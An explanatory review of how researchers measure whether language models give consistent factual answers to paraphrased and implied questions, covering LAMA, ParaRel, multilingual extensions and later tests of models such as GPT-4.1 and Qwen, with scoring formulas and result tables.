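# Inconsistent answers from language models to paraphrased and implied questions

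## How researchers ask a language model what it knows

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to appear in a text. A model trained on enough text can also answer questions about the people, places and events it describes, but its answers do not always agree. The same model may give one city as a person's birthplace and another when someone rewords the question. It may also give the right city but answer no when asked whether the person comes from the country that city is in. These contradictions are a nuisance for users, and they make it hard for researchers to find out what a model has learned, because it is unclear which answer, if either, counts as evidence.

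### From predicting words to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a program hides words from the network, compares the network's guesses with the real words, and adjusts the network's weights so that the next guesses are slightly better. The hidden units are strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody labels the text by hand, so the program can use a very large amount of it.

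There are two common ways to hide the words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, masked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the network to restore them from the context on both sides. Their training text, a collection of books plus the English Wikipedia, came to about 3.3 billion words. Models of the GPT family see only what stands to the left and predict what comes next. For these next-word models, the probability of a whole text is the product of the predictions along the way:

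p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The same predictions can produce new text. *EMTeC* (2024), a study of how people read machine-generated passages, describes how the software adds one predicted word, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. A large enough next-word model can do many tasks this way with no further training. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), received its tasks purely as text, sometimes with a few worked examples before them.

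Still, a pretrained model has learned to predict the next token of a web page rather than to follow a user's instructions, and it may well continue a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem in three steps. First, hired labelers wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model towards outputs that the second one scored highly. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

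Current training follows the same outline at a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its training process in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then began fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The selected material already contained instruction data, so the line between a "pretrained" and an "instruction-trained" model is less sharp than it was in 2018.

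Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined whether later training changes the facts in a network or only how it answers. To find where a model holds a fact, they ran it on a true statement and a false one, copied single internal states from the first run into the second, and recorded which copies pushed the verdict from "false" towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of influential places before and after instruction training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The contents of those places changed somewhat more. States from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the instruction-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that the later training added new representations. The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

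### A fact as a sentence with a gap

Researchers usually test a model for facts with a method borrowed from knowledge bases, which are databases that store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A user looks up the object by leaving its slot blank. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned these triples into sentences by writing one template by hand for each relation, for example "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject and left the object blank to make a cloze query, "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words by their probability in the blank, and its answer counts as correct if "Florence" comes first.

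Petroni and colleagues named their test LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, lists it among the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. LAMA draws on facts about births and deaths, on 41 relations from Wikidata (a set called T-REx), on common-sense statements and on reworded quiz questions. Answers must be single tokens. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) points out that for next-word models the gap must also come at the end of the sentence, because these models cannot use anything after it.

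The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 16.1% of 2,937 birthplaces and 32.3% of the T-REx facts. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues built a knowledge base with a conventional program that extracts triples from text. They gave the program sentences that express the facts in the test, and generous help with matching names. The knowledge base reached 13.8% on birthplaces and 33.8% on T-REx. BERT had only learned to fill gaps, yet it did about as well, without any database design or labelled examples. This result led to the question in the paper's title, which researchers went on to pursue. *Prompting as Probing* (2022), for example, is about using language models to construct knowledge bases.

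These scores need to be interpreted carefully. Always giving the most frequent object for each relation would score 22.0% on T-REx, though only 4.6% on birthplaces. Scores also varied by type of relation, with 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as countries and capitals, and 24.3% on those that pair many with many. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur near which places, without having "understood" any sentence about a birth.

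They also saw that other wordings of the template did better or worse for some relations, so they treated each score as a lower bound on what the model knows. They argued that a knowledge base has the same limitation, since a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing back if the database calls the relation "works-for". The analogy is only partial, because the model still gives an answer when the wording doesn't suit it. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, noted that the LAMA set-up doesn't let a model answer that it doesn't know. A second wording can therefore produce a conflicting answer where a database would return nothing. The score is also not a reliable lower bound, because a model can sometimes guess the right word from superficial cues in the sentence.

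### Two meanings of "probe"

Petroni and colleagues called LAMA a probe, meaning a question or fill-in sentence that a researcher puts to a model. A clearer name is "probe question". The result of a probe question is the answer the model outputs.

Other papers in the same literature use "probe" to mean a small classifier, and the researcher never has to ask the model anything. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher feeds a text x to a trained model f and records the activations at some layer l, a list of numbers written f_l(x). The researcher then trains a separate classifier g to predict a property z from those numbers alone. If z is whether a statement is true, the researcher fits g on some of a set of statements labelled true or false and tests it on the rest. "Trained probe" is the better name for g. Much of the later work on truth directions, which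 are directions in activation space along which true and false statements separate, uses very simple trained probes.

A trained probe may succeed because it has memorised its training examples. One check is to see whether it can also learn randomly shuffled labels. Belinkov sees a more serious problem in the fact that the classifier is disconnected from the model once the activations have been recorded. Good performance by g shows that the information is present in f_l(x), but not that the model uses it when answering. Probe questions, by contrast, show the model's answers but reveal little about where they came from.

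### Accuracy and two kinds of consistency

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave BERT three fill-in-the-blank sentences about Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman born in Amsterdam. The sentences came from ParaRel, their collection of reworded LAMA queries. BERT ranked Amsterdam first for "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___", Madagascar first for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___", and Luxembourg first for "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person".

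BERT gets this fact right on LAMA because LAMA contains only the first sentence. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the facts. Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent questions to which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. On Pauw's birthplace, BERT's paraphrase consistency is zero. Implication consistency is the extent to which a model's answers to related but non-equivalent questions are logically compatible. For example, if a model answers that Pauw was born in Amsterdam, it should also answer that he was born in the Netherlands and not in Paris.

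The answers to equivalent questions imply each other, so paraphrase consistency is, strictly speaking, a special case of implication consistency. Distinguishing them is useful because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The invented answers below show each property occurring alone. Accuracy is scored on the first sentence only, as in LAMA.

| What the model has | "Pauw was born in ___" | "Pauw is native to ___" | "Was Pauw born in the Netherlands?" |
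|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | No |
| Paraphrase consistency only | Paris | Paris | Yes |
| Implication consistency only | Paris | Madrid | No |

The last row may look odd. Paris and Madrid contradict each other, but "No" fits both.

Real cases come close to these patterns. Kassner and Schütze gave BERT the sentence "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___" and got Moscow, the correct answer. When they inserted "not", they got Moscow again. An extreme case of consistency without accuracy is a baseline scored by Elazar and colleagues, which ignores the subject and always names the most common object for a relation. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar tendency in several recent trained models, which gave highly stable answers to reworded questions, often with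 low accuracy.

Accuracy and consistency are partly related. A person has only one birthplace, so a model that names it correctly under every wording is also consistent. If two wordings yield different cities, at least one answer is wrong, and a researcher can tell this without knowing where the person was born. Researchers can therefore test consistency without an answer key. But two different answers do not always conflict. Elazar and colleagues do not count a city and its country as a contradiction, and "Greece" and "Kosovo" are both correct answers to a question about Albania's neighbours.

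### Wording and chance

A model's answers can also vary when the wording stays fixed. The network outputs probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into words. In one LAMA example, BERT had to fill in the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. It gave Rome and Florence (the right answer) the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or about 17% each. A program that picked answers at random using these probabilities would name each city about one time in six. If someone asked twice and got both cities, the difference would come from the random choice rather than from the wording.

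In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) separate tests that vary the input from tests that draw several outputs for one input. They warn about the second kind in particular. Chat systems often choose words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest words. At high temperature, a system picks words that it would otherwise rarely produce, and this alone raises the measured inconsistency.

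Deterministic decoding takes the most probable word every time. The same prompt then gives the same answer, barring small numerical differences between runs, and any difference between the answers to two prompts comes from the prompts. LAMA and ParaRel both work this way, since they score only the top-ranked word. However, this makes a near tie look the same as a firm preference. BERT's answer for Conti is recorded as Rome, and the score does not show that a very small shift in the probabilities would have made it Florence.

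### What "world model" means

A language model's world model, as the term is used here, is whatever in it represents how things are and accounts for its answers across many questions. Some researchers reserve the term for something more elaborate, such as an internal simulation that a system can run forward to predict events, but questions about consistency don't require that. A world model need not involve awareness or even be accurate. A network that represents Pauw as a Parisian, and answers accordingly however anyone asks, has a world model that is mistaken about Pauw. A learned association that produces "Amsterdam" after the words "was born in", but has no effect on any other sentence about Pauw, hardly qualifies because it explains only one answer.

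The read-out, the step that turns what a model represents into an answer to a particular prompt, can fail by itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared trained probes with the models' own answers on statements with and without negation, in six pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several of the pretrained models answered poorly until instruction training corrected their answers. So when BERT gives Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam under one wording and Madagascar under another, the network may represent no particular birthplace for him, or it may represent one that the second wording fails to bring out.

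## Measuring contradictory answers to paraphrased questions

BERT's three birthplaces for Adriaan Pauw don't show how common contradictions are, since anyone who looks for them can find a few. To measure this, Elazar and colleagues needed a rule for scoring answers and a large set of reworded questions, which became ParaRel, short for "paraphrase relations". The models they tested date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny by present standards, so the scores below don't describe current models. Later researchers have kept the measures, though, and most of the difficulties with ParaRel apply to any test of its kind.

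### Scoring pairs of answers

ParaRel groups its fill-in sentences by relation. Each relation has a set of patterns, which are templates like LAMA's, such as "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]". A program puts a subject, say the television series *Seinfeld*, into every pattern and records the word the model ranks first for the blank. It then compares the answers two at a time. A relation with n patterns gives n(n−1)/2 pairs for each fact, and the consistency score is the share of those pairs that agree. For a relation with a set D of facts:

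consistency = (1/|D|) × Σ over d in D of [agreeing pairs for d ÷ n(n−1)/2]

A model's overall score is the average over relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

Suppose a model receives five paraphrases of a question about which network aired *Seinfeld*, and answers NBC to three and ABC to two. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, three agree on NBC and one agrees on ABC, so the score is 40%. A model that answered ABC three times and NBC twice would also score 40%, even though it gave the correct answer, NBC, less often.

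Elazar and colleagues also report two measures that depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Accuracy, as before, uses only LAMA's original wording. The stricter measure counts a fact only if the model gets it right under every pattern of the relation. The *Seinfeld* example scores zero on this measure, and would still score zero if four of the five answers were NBC.

The pairwise score is the chance that two different wordings, picked at random, get the same answer. It is lower than the share of wordings that get the model's usual answer. For example, if a model gives the same answer to four of five wordings and a different answer to the fifth, four of the ten pairs don't match, so it scores 60% rather than 80%. A model that is perfectly consistent on some facts and erratic on others could also average 60%, and the average doesn't distinguish the two cases.

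Adding patterns doesn't lower the pairwise score unless the new wordings are harder than the old ones. It can lower the strict score but never raise it, because each new pattern is another chance for the model to get the fact wrong. ParaRel's relations have between 2 and 20 patterns, so strict scores for different relations are not really comparable. Researchers still find the strict measure useful. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), for example, separates the questions that a model gets right under at least one wording from those it gets right under all of them.

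### Building the test

Elazar and colleagues started from LAMA's single pattern for each of 41 relations and dropped three relations that were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of things. They then added the correct paraphrases from LPAQA, an earlier collection that software had generated, partly by translating sentences into another language and back. Next they searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, extracted more patterns from these by hand, and wrote others themselves. Two other members of the team reviewed the whole list and discarded any pattern they couldn't agree on. This left 328 patterns for 38 relations, an average of 8.63 per relation.

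Most of the rewordings are slight. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 replaced a word with a synonym, as in "died in" and "expired at". Sixteen changed small function words, ten changed the tense, and seven switched between active and passive, as in "[X] is owned by [Y]" and "[Y] owns [X]". (A pair could count under several headings.)

The facts came from T-REx. Elazar and colleagues kept only the 26,813 facts whose object was a single token for all the models. They measured consistency only on the 31 relations where, at least in principle, each subject has one correct object. For the seven relations that allow several correct answers, such as shares-border-with, they computed the same pairwise figure but called it determinism. BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two standard sizes, scored 52.9% on determinism. They explain that the blank always stands for the object because a blank subject can have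 many correct answers, as in "___ was born in Amsterdam."

A pretrained model often fills a blank with a word that is not an answer. For "Showtime originally aired on ___", it may produce "tv", which continues the sentence naturally but doesn't name a channel. The researchers therefore let the models choose only among words that occur as objects of the relation in the data, such as Paris, London and Tokyo for born-in.

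A shorter list makes the test easier because fewer wrong answers leave fewer ways to disagree. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, a later audit of ParaRel, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) note that the relation located-in-continent has five options. Two random guesses would agree one time in five. Elazar and colleagues conclude that scores would be even lower with the full vocabulary. That is likely but not certain, since a model that answered "tv" to every wording would count as consistent. The short lists also help explain why BERT-large's accuracy is 48.1% here, well above its T-REx score on LAMA.

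### What the models scored

The tests covered three versions of BERT, one of them trained to fill in whole words instead of pieces of words. They also covered two sizes each of RoBERTa and ALBERT, 2019 successors to BERT that were likewise trained to fill in masked words. The table gives average percentages over the 31 relations. Its first row is the baseline that always gives the most common object.

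| Model | Right on LAMA's wording | Pairs that agree | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| BERT-large, whole words | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

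BERT-large was the most consistent model, but its answers still differed in almost four out of ten pairs of paraphrases. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's wording and 29.5% right with every wording, so it missed roughly two in five of the facts it got right with LAMA's wording when they were phrased some other way. Testing a single wording also overlooks facts that the model gets right with a different one. BERT-large gave the right answer for 65.7% of the facts with at least one wording.

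Elazar and colleagues take the remaining third as evidence that BERT had failed to store much of T-REx, since a typical relation has eight or nine patterns for asking about it. The 65.7% probably overestimates what BERT had learned, because each extra pattern gives it another chance to guess the right word.

The averages combine relations with very different scores. BERT-large scored 92% on capital-of and 44% on owned-by. It named Cardiff as the capital of Wales for all three wordings printed as an example, but answered Microsoft, Google and Sony to three wordings of a question about who developed iCloud. Accuracy and consistency tended to rise together across relations, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model.

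The researchers then split the facts by whether any pattern had produced the correct answer. BERT-large's answers agreed in 65.2% of pairs for facts where at least one pattern had, and in 48.1% for the rest. The second figure equals the model's accuracy only by coincidence. The researchers took the gap as a sign that a model is more consistent on facts it has learned. But both figures differ noticeably from what one would expect if a fact were either stored or missing. About a third of the pairs disagreed even when BERT-large could produce the right answer, and nearly half agreed on a false answer when it never did. For example, it answered three times that Microsoft, rather than Yahoo, made Yahoo! Messenger.

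The 65.2% also includes some agreement on false answers, because a fact is in that group if the model answers just one of its patterns correctly. Hagström and colleagues counted only the pairs that agreed on the right answer, which lowered BERT-large's figure from 64% to 57% on their corrected version of ParaRel.

To examine whether BERT is sensitive to grammar alone or confused by unfamiliar vocabulary, Elazar and colleagues used a parser to find pairs of patterns that differ only in syntax. BERT-large gave the same answer for 67.5% of these pairs. The figure was 78.7% for pairs with the same syntax and the same main words, where only tense or word order changes. The subsets cover different patterns from the main test, so neither number can be compared directly with the 61.1%. Still, BERT-large gave different answers for about one pair in five in the second group, which includes changes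 as small as "is developed by" to "was developed by". BERT's activations at the blank also depended on form, clustering by pattern more than by subject.

### How the training text affects the scores

Larger versions of each model did better than smaller ones. To test the effect of the amount of training text, Elazar and colleagues ran ParaRel on four RoBERTa-style models that other researchers had trained on different-sized samples of Wikipedia and books. Accuracy rose with each increase in text, from 11.2% with one million tokens to 17.3% with ten million, 22.1% with a hundred million and 38.0% with a billion. Consistency fell from 37.1% to 29.8% with the first increase, then rose to 31.5% and 50.6% with the next two.

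The model trained on the least text was more consistent than the next two. It also had far fewer parameters, which the researchers suggest may be the reason, but they could not separate the effect of model size from that of training data. A model with very little factual knowledge can also score well on consistency by repeating the same few common answers. This one got only 2.8% of facts right under every wording.

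BERT's lead over RoBERTa surprised the researchers, because RoBERTa had done better on most other language tasks. They suspect the cause is Wikipedia, which made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's and ALBERT's. A model that also trains on a lot of other text may forget or contradict facts it learned from Wikipedia. The training objective doesn't prevent this, because if Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit disagree about something, a model can predict both well by giving one answer in an encyclopaedic style and another in a chatty one.

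The small RoBERTas fit this explanation. The one trained on a billion tokens of Wikipedia and books came within two percentage points of the full RoBERTa-base on accuracy and consistency, and scored slightly higher on the strict measure (18.0% against 16.4%). The full model's much larger and more varied corpus seems to have added little. However, no experiment in this study varied only the share of Wikipedia in the training data.

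The test may also favour models trained heavily on Wikipedia. T-REx pairs its facts with Wikipedia abstracts, and some of ParaRel's patterns come from Wikipedia sentences, so BERT may have had more training on the phrasing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models, such as GPT-3, do not always help. Scale did help later, though slowly. The LLaMA models that Hagström and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 67% to 71%, compared with 60% for BERT-large on the same questions.

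### The constant-answer baseline

Training a model only to raise the pairwise score could produce a model very like the baseline in the first row of the table, whose perfect consistency reflects no knowledge of any particular subject.

The strict measure only partly prevents this. The baseline gives the same answer to every wording of a question, so it keeps its full 23.1%. That is higher than RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-base, three of the seven models, and only 6.4 points below BERT-large's 29.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because building the baseline requires looking up the most common object in the answer key, and the models had no such help. Even so, the baseline makes BERT-large's score much less impressive.

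Real models don't answer this uniformly, but they also use shortcuts. Hagström and colleagues found nine relations in which the subject's name often contains the answer, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by ___". BERT-large gave the same answer to both questions in 81% of paraphrase pairs for facts of this kind, and in 55% for the other facts in the same relations. A model can copy the answer from the subject's name however the question is phrased, without knowing the fact.

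### Whether the paraphrases are equivalent

A model has not contradicted itself if it gives different answers to two sentences that differ in meaning. Elazar and colleagues concede that their patterns are not strictly logically equivalent, and call them quasi-paraphrases, a term from linguistics for sentences that people treat as meaning the same thing. Some are looser than others. For example, a musician "represented by music label [Y]" has a record company, while one "represented by [Y]" might only have an agent.

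The researchers responded by having people check the patterns. They took up to five patterns per relation, paired each with LAMA's original pattern, and filled both with the same subject and object. They mixed in control pairs from different relations and asked graduate students in language processing which pairs were paraphrases. The students agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of the 156 supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of the 61 controls. The researchers then used the disagreements to correct further problems.

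This answers the objection that the patterns are clearly different questions, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only one student judged each pair, and students had to label a pair again when their judgement differed from the researchers' label. They also read completed sentences, and they compared each pattern only with LAMA's original, whereas the score uses every pair of patterns.

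In the Pauw example, "Pauw is native to Amsterdam" is an acceptable, if stiff, paraphrase of "Pauw was born in Amsterdam". But when the last word is missing, "native to" leads a reader to expect a country or region. It is also a stock phrase in descriptions of plants and animals, which may explain the answer "Madagascar".

Hagström and colleagues found several other faults in the data. Some subjects appeared twice with different objects. For example, the SNES-CD, an abandoned games console, had both Sony and Nintendo as its producer. The official-language relation had so many of these repeats (280 out of 900 entries) that they removed it because its questions don't have single answers. Some answers within a list also overlapped, such as Glasgow and Scotland for the born-in relation. Under Elazar and colleagues' definition, a model can name a city once and its country the next time and still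 be consistent, but their program only checks whether the two predictions are equal, so it marks the pair as a disagreement. Some patterns were also awkward English, such as "[X] died at [Y]" for cities and "[X] is native to [Y]".

BERT-large scored lower where the sentences were awkward or the answers overlapped. In the six relations with awkward patterns, it gave the same answer to both sentences in 72% of pairs when both were well formed, 48% when one was awkward, and 32% when both were. In the twelve relations with overlapping answers, it did so in 51% of pairs, against 67% in the other eighteen, although those relations may differ in other ways too. So some of the contradictions ParaRel counts come from faults in the test. But BERT-large still gave different answers in 28% of the well-formed pairs and in a third of the pairs from relations without overlapping answers. Removing the duplicates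 and the official-language relation left its overall score almost unchanged, at 60%.

How much allowance to make for awkward English depends partly on what one wants from a model. Hagström and colleagues point out that people easily understand "died at Edinburgh", and they think a reliable model shouldn't change its answer because of such wording.

### Other languages

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended the test to 45 more languages and called the result mParaRel. They ran the English patterns through five machine translation systems. They kept any translation that at least two systems agreed on, and all translations from Microsoft's system, which native speakers had found reliable. They also included the patterns from an existing multilingual version of LAMA. Fourteen native speakers then reviewed half the patterns in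 eleven languages, rejecting 16% on average and correcting another 20%.

The two models were mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In English, mBERT was about as consistent as ordinary BERT. Across all the languages, both models averaged 43% consistency, and most languages scored well below English. In the eleven languages where native speakers reviewed the translated patterns, their corrections changed the results in only a couple of cases, by one or two percentage points. No native speaker reviewed the patterns in 34 other languages, so poor translations may have affected the results there.

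Fierro and Søgaard also found that removing the full stop from the end of the English sentences lowered BERT's consistency from 57% to 53% and its accuracy from 39% to 32%. For mBERT, the same change raised consistency in Chinese by five points and lowered it in Japanese by three. Because languages differ in how they use final punctuation, the researchers left it out when comparing languages.

The Japanese results are a naturally occurring example of the constant-answer problem. Without final punctuation, mBERT was about as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English (53%), but its accuracy was only 15% in Japanese, compared with 35% in English. The share of pairs whose answers were both in agreement and correct was 10% in Japanese and 28% in English. Much of the agreement in Japanese came from mBERT wrongly giving the same frequent word for different wordings.

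## Whether newer models still change their answers with the wording

Newer models still change their answers when someone rewords a question, though the best of them seem to do it less often than BERT did. The improvement is hard to measure because researchers have moved from fill-in-the-blank sentences with a fixed list of possible words to questions that a model answers freely, and scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

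### Scale and retrieval in pretrained models

Hagström and colleagues extended the older kind of test to the LLaMA models of 2023, which were pretrained on over a trillion tokens and had no instruction training. On ParaRel*, their corrected version of ParaRel, consistency rose by about one percentage point each time LLaMA doubled in size, reaching 71% at 65 billion parameters. At that rate, a model would have to be about half a million times larger to reach 90%. The 65-billion-parameter model got 75% of the facts right with LAMA's wording, but gave the right answer with every wording for only 43%.

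Retrieval helped more. In a retrieval system, a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Atlas, which works this way, received 20 Wikipedia passages per query. It gave matching answers to 74% of the paraphrase pairs with 330 million parameters and 77% with 880 million. When the researchers withheld the passages, the smaller version fell to 60%, the same as BERT-large, although they note that Atlas had not learned to work without them.

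### How much of a model's error comes from wording

A model may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how someone phrased it, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a way to separate them. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that a model gets right, the chance that two random wordings are both right or both wrong is:

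P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)]

Here E means the average over problems, and A is the overall accuracy. The term θ(1 − θ) is the variance in correctness within one problem, which only the wording can cause. Dividing its average by the total variance, A(1 − A), gives the share of the variance that comes from wording.

A model that is 80% accurate could get every wording of four problems right and every wording of a fifth wrong, in which case wording accounts for none of the variance in its correctness. It could also get four out of five wordings right on every problem. Wording then accounts for all of the variance, and P_C drops from 100% to 68%.

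On one set of problems, a RoBERTa model trained on the task was 84.6% accurate and had a P_C of 90.1%. By the formula above, wording caused about 38% of its variance. Curie, a version of GPT-3, had nearly the same P_C (88.0%) but was 51.3% accurate, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Its consistency therefore reflects little knowledge, like that of ParaRel's constant-answer baseline.

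### Thirteen later models

The most detailed figures for later models come from *Same Question, Different Answers*, in which Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models. Four were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The other nine were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The GPT models and the six Qwen 3 models have had instruction training, but the researchers don't specify which versions of the two Llama models and Qwen 2.5 they used.

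The questions came from four benchmarks. SimpleQA has short, difficult factual questions, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and decoding was deterministic.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a more casual tone". A program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the rest asked exactly the same thing. Finally, the researchers ran an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and kept a paraphrase only if it and the original each followed from the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements matched the filters' in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on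 the benchmark.

Faghih and colleagues graded each answer and compared the grades across wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. Two flip rates are based only on whether answers were correct. The first is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording for which the most common grade is not "correct". The second is the share of questions not answered correctly in the original wording for which the most common grade is "correct". The reliability gap is the difference between how often a model was right on at least one wording and how often it was right on all of them.

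These are the results for GPT-4.1, in percent:

| Measure | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Right by the most common grade | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Flips from correct | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
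| Flips to correct | 7.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Questions with conflicting grades | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| Right on at least one wording | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Right on every wording | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 84.6 or 88.1 |

The last row has two figures for each mathematics benchmark because the researchers' own tables disagree.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% on the original wording and 38.4% after rewording, by the most common grade. But 11.3% of its correct answers were no longer correct (4.3% of all questions), and 7.2% of the others became correct (4.4% of all questions). Because these changes cancelled out, studies that look at total scores can easily miss them. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures how changes to the vocabulary and syntax of benchmark questions affect the scores and ranking of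 23 models.

Across the 13 models, average accuracy typically moved by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. Mismatch rates reached 23.3%, and up to 47.6% of questions had conflicting grades. Both maximums come from the smallest Qwen 3 model, so they are weak evidence of what a user of a large model would see.

The figures for conflicting grades may also be too low. GPT-4.1 was right on at least one wording for 85.7% of TruthfulQA questions and on every wording for 58.5%. So at least 27.2% of the questions must have received conflicting grades, but the reported figure is 21.0%. The researchers seem to have counted conflicts differently in different tables.

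### Faulty paraphrases

All 13 models had lower average accuracy on the reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. They may have memorised the originals during training. Faghih and colleagues reply that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models also get some problems right only after the wording changes. Another possible cause is that some rewordings changed the problem. Human checkers disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked.

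To test whether faulty paraphrases caused the mismatches, the researchers added GPT-5 as a second judge and kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both judges accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while the smallest Qwen model's rose from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain about a third of GPT-4.1's mismatches, but they don't explain the Qwen model's.

In the same data, GPT-4.1 got one of two random wordings of a GSM8K problem right and the other wrong about 8% of the time. Its average accuracy was 89.7%, so by Srikanth and colleagues' formula, wording accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variance in its correctness. Many of its few mistakes are on problems it can solve when they are worded differently.

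### What the grades leave out

On the two factual benchmarks, other language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. If a model answers one wording by saying that Adriaan Pauw was born in Paris and another by saying Madrid, both answers are graded incorrect and the contradiction isn't counted, as it would have been in ParaRel. However, a wrong answer to one wording and "I don't know" to another count as a conflict, even though they don't contradict each other.

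Counting only changes in grade affects the comparison between models. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini had a mismatch rate of 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1, but it may not be steadier. It answered 80% of the original questions incorrectly, so it had many more chances to swap one wrong answer for another without changing its grade. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had conflicting grades on 47.2% of SimpleQA questions but was right on at least one wording for only 2.4%, so nearly all its conflicts must have been between answering wrongly and not answering.

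For mathematics, the researchers also compared the models' final answers. Two wordings of a MATH-500 problem got different grades from Llama-3-8B 11% of the time, but different final answers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 3% and 5%. Grades miss much more of the inconsistency in a weak model because it often gives two different wrong answers, which get the same grade. The researchers didn't make a similar comparison for the factual questions, so the true rate of contradiction on SimpleQA could be well above the reported one.

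### Whether one correct answer shows knowledge

GPT-4.1 correctly answered 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in their original wording when they were asked in at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret such cases as "latent" knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. In an appendix, they argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a model answers freely. A model that knew only that the capital of France is a city, for instance, would have to guess among thousands of cities.

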